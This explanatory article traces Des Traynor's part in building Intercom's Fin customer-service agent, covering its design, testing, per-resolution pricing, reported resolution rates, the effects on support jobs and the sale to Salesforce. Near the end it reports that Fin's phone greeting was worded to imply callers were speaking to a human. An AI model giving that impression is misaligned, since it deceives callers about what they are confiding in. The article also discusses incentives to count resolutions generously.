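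The accounts agree fairly well on who did what. Reid saw what the technology could do, and his group built the core of the product. McCabe decided to bet the company's money on it. Traynor persuaded McCabe and then had a large part in running the work. A June 2024 biography from the Dalkey Book Festival says he led all of Intercom's research and development.

### From summaries to the Fin agent

The first features let support staff click a button to summarise a conversation, or to expand or reword a reply. About 20 people from outside the AI group joined the work. Traynor told Podjarny that Intercom started with tools for support staff because mistakes would do less harm there. An employee can ignore a bad summary, but a customer who gets a wrong answer may act on it without the business ever finding out.

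Intercom already had a product called Resolution Bot, which matched customers' questions to answers that staff had written in advance. According to McCabe, it sometimes resolved half of a business's queries, but only after a lot of programming work. Intercom had also built a chatbot with GPT-3, which gave made-up answers. GPT-3.5 was better, but testers could still get it to talk about things it had no information about.

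In January 2023 Intercom heard that GPT-4 was coming, and found that with the right instructions this model made up far less. It launched Fin in March to businesses on a waiting list, and opened it to everyone by 13 June. Perhaps 100 people were working on it by then. Fin was an AI agent, meaning that it handled a customer's query itself instead of helping an employee do so. As Traynor described it, the process goes roughly like this:

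1. A customer types a question.
2. Fin searches the business's help articles for relevant passages.
3. The language model writes an answer, giving the articles priority over its general knowledge.
4. If the articles only suggest an answer, Fin tells the customer to check it. If it has no answer, it passes the conversation to a person, often with a summary.

Fin therefore depends on the articles. Traynor said the most common complaint came from businesses whose articles were years out of date. Their support staff had known to ignore the old advice, but Fin repeated it to customers.

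Intercom also had to find out whether each new version worked. Traynor told Podjarny that any system can explain how to reset a password, just as a basic arithmetic test would make him look as clever as Einstein. He had made a similar complaint about programming exams in his doctoral research. Intercom therefore put new models through a "torture test" of hundreds of awkward situations where most people agree on the right response, such as whether a company's agent should recommend a competitor. It then tried the models that passed with a limited number of real customers. By 2024 the company had run about 50 live comparisons of different versions.

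Intercom tried using AI to complete employees' replies as they typed, but the software confused different kinds of customer and put personal information in the wrong place. The company instead built Copilot, a panel beside the conversation where an employee can look for an answer and check it before sending. Traynor said in Ben's Bites' *How Intercom is Leading AI-First Customer Support* (2024) that employees with Copilot handled 30% more conversations a day, but he didn't explain how Intercom had measured this.

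### Charging for answers

Intercom had mostly charged per seat, for each employee who used the software. Traynor gave Asplund a rough formula for how long customers wait: multiply the number of conversations by the average time each one takes, then divide by the number of support staff. If 1,000 conversations take six minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, and an AI agent that resolves half of them removes 50 hours. A business might then reduce its support team from ten people to five, and Intercom would lose half its seat fees from that customer.

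In 2023 McCabe told Asplund that Intercom might lose "a little bit" of this business but that he did not expect severe damage. Traynor was blunter with Pigment, calling Fin "a very cannibalistic, hostile product to our core business".

Intercom responded with outcome-based pricing, charging for each query that Fin resolved. The price began at $1.90, which McCabe said roughly covered the cost, and had fallen to $0.99 by the time Asplund published the interview. Some customers thought $1.90 was a bargain because they were paying $10 to $15 to have a person resolve a query, while others thought it was absurd for software.

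Traynor said in 2025 that Intercom was better off if Fin resolved more than 70 queries in a month, presumably for each seat it lost. At $0.99 each, 70 resolutions bring in $69.30, so a seat was probably worth about $70 a month. His comparison leaves out the cost of producing each answer. He admitted to Pigment that Fin sometimes does a lot of expensive work, then hands the query to a person and earns nothing.

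He also admitted a mistake in how Intercom sold the agent. He had expected businesses to switch from their existing support software to get Fin, but although they liked Fin, they kept the software they had. Intercom took a year to realize that it should offer the agent on top of competitors' software, such as Zendesk's, and adoption then grew quickly.

### What counts as a resolution

McCabe told Asplund that a resolution is a case where Intercom believes Fin's answer fixed the problem and the support team did not have to deal with it. A query is clearly unresolved if the customer asks for a person, but a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves looks much like one who got the right answer.

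Traynor told Podjarny that Intercom could raise the resolution rate well above 50% by letting Fin guess more, but that this would also produce more bad answers. He gave the example of an agent that handled 100,000 conversations a month and made something up in 0.2% of them, which would mislead 200 people a month. He said Fin's rate was not 0.2%, but did not say what it was.

Traynor argued in CMC Markets' *The AI-Native Approach with Des Traynor* (2025) that charging by results gives Intercom a strong reason to improve Fin. It also gives Intercom a reason to count results generously. Traynor described a similar problem in Complex Systems' *Your support rep is also trapped in this call*, an interview with the writer Patrick McKenzie from about December 2025, in which he said call centre staff hang up on customers because their managers have set targets for short calls. A resolution rate can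 be distorted in the same way once a company's income depends on it. Intercom's customers have some protection, since they can read Fin's conversations, see bad answers and stop using it.

The reported rates have risen a long way:

| Date | Queries resolved | Left for people, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 23–24% | 760–770 |
| 2024 | About 50% | 500 |
| 2025 | 63–65% | 350–370 |
| About December 2025 | 67% | 330 |
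| September 2026 | 76% | 240 |

Traynor gave all of these figures except the last, which comes from Salesforce (2026), by then Fin's owner. He gave McKenzie the launch figure in retrospect. It fits poorly with his remark to Pigment that anybody can reach 20% or 30% and that such a rate is "not worth deploying".

If the share of conversations Fin resolves rises from 50% to 76%, the number left for people falls from 500 to 240 per 1,000, and Intercom's fee, at $0.99 per resolution, rises from $495 to about $752. The work left for people may fall by much less, because Fin takes the easy questions and the rest take longer on average. If each of the 240 took twice as long as the earlier 500 did on average, people would spend almost as many hours as before. Traynor also told McKenzie that people who get a quick, good answer often come back with five more questions, which would add to the total.

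All of these figures come from people selling the product. The best outside comparison is with a competitor, Zendesk. In *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*, Tutova (2026) reports that its chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, is also betting on outcome-based pricing, which supports Traynor's view of where prices were going. Zendesk's "up to 90%" figure does little to confirm Fin's resolution rate, because Zendesk also sells AI for customer service and the figure is not an average.

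### What he said would happen to support staff

In the 2023 joint interview, Traynor said the future of customer support was "AI plus humans". McCabe went further, saying "We're not going to replace humans", and predicted big teams of people who would teach bots and deal with what the bots could not. Traynor expected support staff to answer each new question once, after which the software could answer it, and to take complicated problems and angry or urgent customers. He thought that if AI handled 80% of queries, many businesses could afford to offer telephone calls for the first time.

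By 2024 he was saying Fin resolved half of queries but would not reach 100% "anytime soon", because there would always be odd cases. He told Ben's Bites that support teams would have new jobs, such as knowledge manager and conversation designer. But when Podjarny asked about the next five or ten years, Traynor said the support team of the future could be 10% the size of today's, a size that would still fit the description "AI plus humans".

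He told Podjarny that he expected such a large change because early AI products took over one step of a job, such as writing a summary, but the next ones would do a whole task and later ones would replace entire departments. He had heard all three kinds of offer from start-ups in one week of 2023. One offered to help salespeople write emails, and another to research a list of contacts and send the emails itself. The third needed only a description of the customers a business wanted and would do everything up to booking the meetings.

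Podjarny asked whether an agent was really autonomous if the customer still had to confirm that it had solved the problem. Traynor replied that the test was whether the business's need "get[s] resolved without human intervention", and admitted that he had not fully thought it out. This test covers the company's employees but leaves the customer's part unclear. If customers have to explain a problem three times before Fin solves it, they are doing some of the work that the business has saved.

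His example of software that could replace a department was 11x, which sells AI for finding sales prospects. Earlier in the conversation, he had listed 11x among his investments. According to *How Intercom Rebuilt Itself for the AI Era*, he has made more than 80 investments, including Notion and the AI video company Synthesia. He therefore stands to gain financially if his forecasts come true, both as a seller of AI agents and as an investor in other companies' AI, which is a reason to check his numbers. However, he also acted on the forecast when it threatened Intercom's main source of income.

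On 15 June 2024 Traynor was on a Dalkey Book Festival panel called "Robocop: Policing the Robots, Who gets to Control AI?" The festival's page does not record what he said. When he discussed control with Podjarny that year, he meant a business's control over its own agent, not whether governments or AI companies should have the final say. An airline, for example, would still decide whether to give free seats to people who miss their flights, and a bank would need a way to stop a cheerful bot from answering someone whose account hackers were emptying.

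In 2025 Traynor told CMC Markets that language models could handle most customer service. He had also changed his explanation for the 35% of queries that Fin did not resolve. He said they were often not too hard for Fin, but writing down all the rules it would need was so tedious that businesses let people do the work. If he is right, the limit depends partly on how much effort businesses put into writing those rules, and Fin could come to resolve more queries.

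McKenzie, who had once worked in customer support, asked him about the job later that year. Traynor said businesses often wondered what to do with their staff if Fin resolved 67% of queries. His answer was to stop hiring for a year, because so many support workers leave anyway. He acknowledged that his customers' support teams were getting smaller, and said some of the best people were moving into jobs running the AI, at salaries closer to an engineer's.

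Traynor and McKenzie agreed that many people take support work as a way into a company and then move to sales or product management. A hiring freeze spares current employees, but it leaves fewer entry-level jobs, so fewer people would get that chance. Traynor himself said there were fewer new jobs than old ones.

He also told McKenzie about Fin's phone version, which came out in 2025. Callers who knew they had reached a machine kept repeating "human", so Intercom changed the greeting to ask them to describe their whole problem. "We don't say it's a human, but we imply that", Traynor said. He argued that callers gave better descriptions and so got better help. That may be true, but callers might also want to know what they are talking to, especially since he said in the same interview that people tell an AI agent things they would be embarrassed to tell a person.

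Traynor gave a half-hour keynote at SXSW London on 2 June 2026. The organisers' summary, *Des Traynor On the Age of AI*, compares the move to autonomous customer service with the arrival of electricity. The comparison may be theirs rather than his.

### The new name and the sale to Salesforce

Intercom had renamed itself Fin, after its agent, in May 2026 to reflect its move to AI customer agents, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish tech unicorn Fin acquired by Salesforce in €3.1bn deal*. By then the company was selling versions of the agent for sales and online shopping as well as support. It had also moved the agent to its own model, Apex 1.0. Two years earlier, Traynor had told Podjarny he did not know whether a model trained only on support conversations would do better than one that had also read Shakespeare. Salesforce has since said that Apex resolves more queries than the leading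 general models, but it made that claim when announcing that it was buying the company.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, agreed on 15 June to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, the company. Intercom was valued at $1.3 billion in 2018. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Acquires Fin and Leaves Us Reading Between the Agentic Lines* (2026) gives both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the news, and notes that the company's figure of $400 million in annual recurring revenue was self-reported.

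In 2024, Traynor told Ben's Bites that he worried about start-ups building small AI tools for Salesforce's support software, because Salesforce was sure to build its own. Salesforce built one, Agentforce, and then bought Fin. Salesforce said Agentforce suited companies that wanted a heavily customised system, while smaller companies could get Fin running quickly.

Founders and employees were to share half the sale price, according to The Currency's *Founders and employees to share half of Fin's $3.6bn price tag*. The Irish Times expected big payouts for McCabe and Traynor in *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026), but did not say how much Traynor would get.

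Salesforce completed the purchase on 10 September, though it had expected to do so between November and January. It put Fin into its AI Labs division and quoted McCabe, still Fin's chief executive, but did not mention Traynor. His job since then is unclear. In May 2026 the company listed him as Chief Strategy Officer and a board member, overseeing research and development in Dublin and London, and on 15 June The Irish Times called him its head of research and development.
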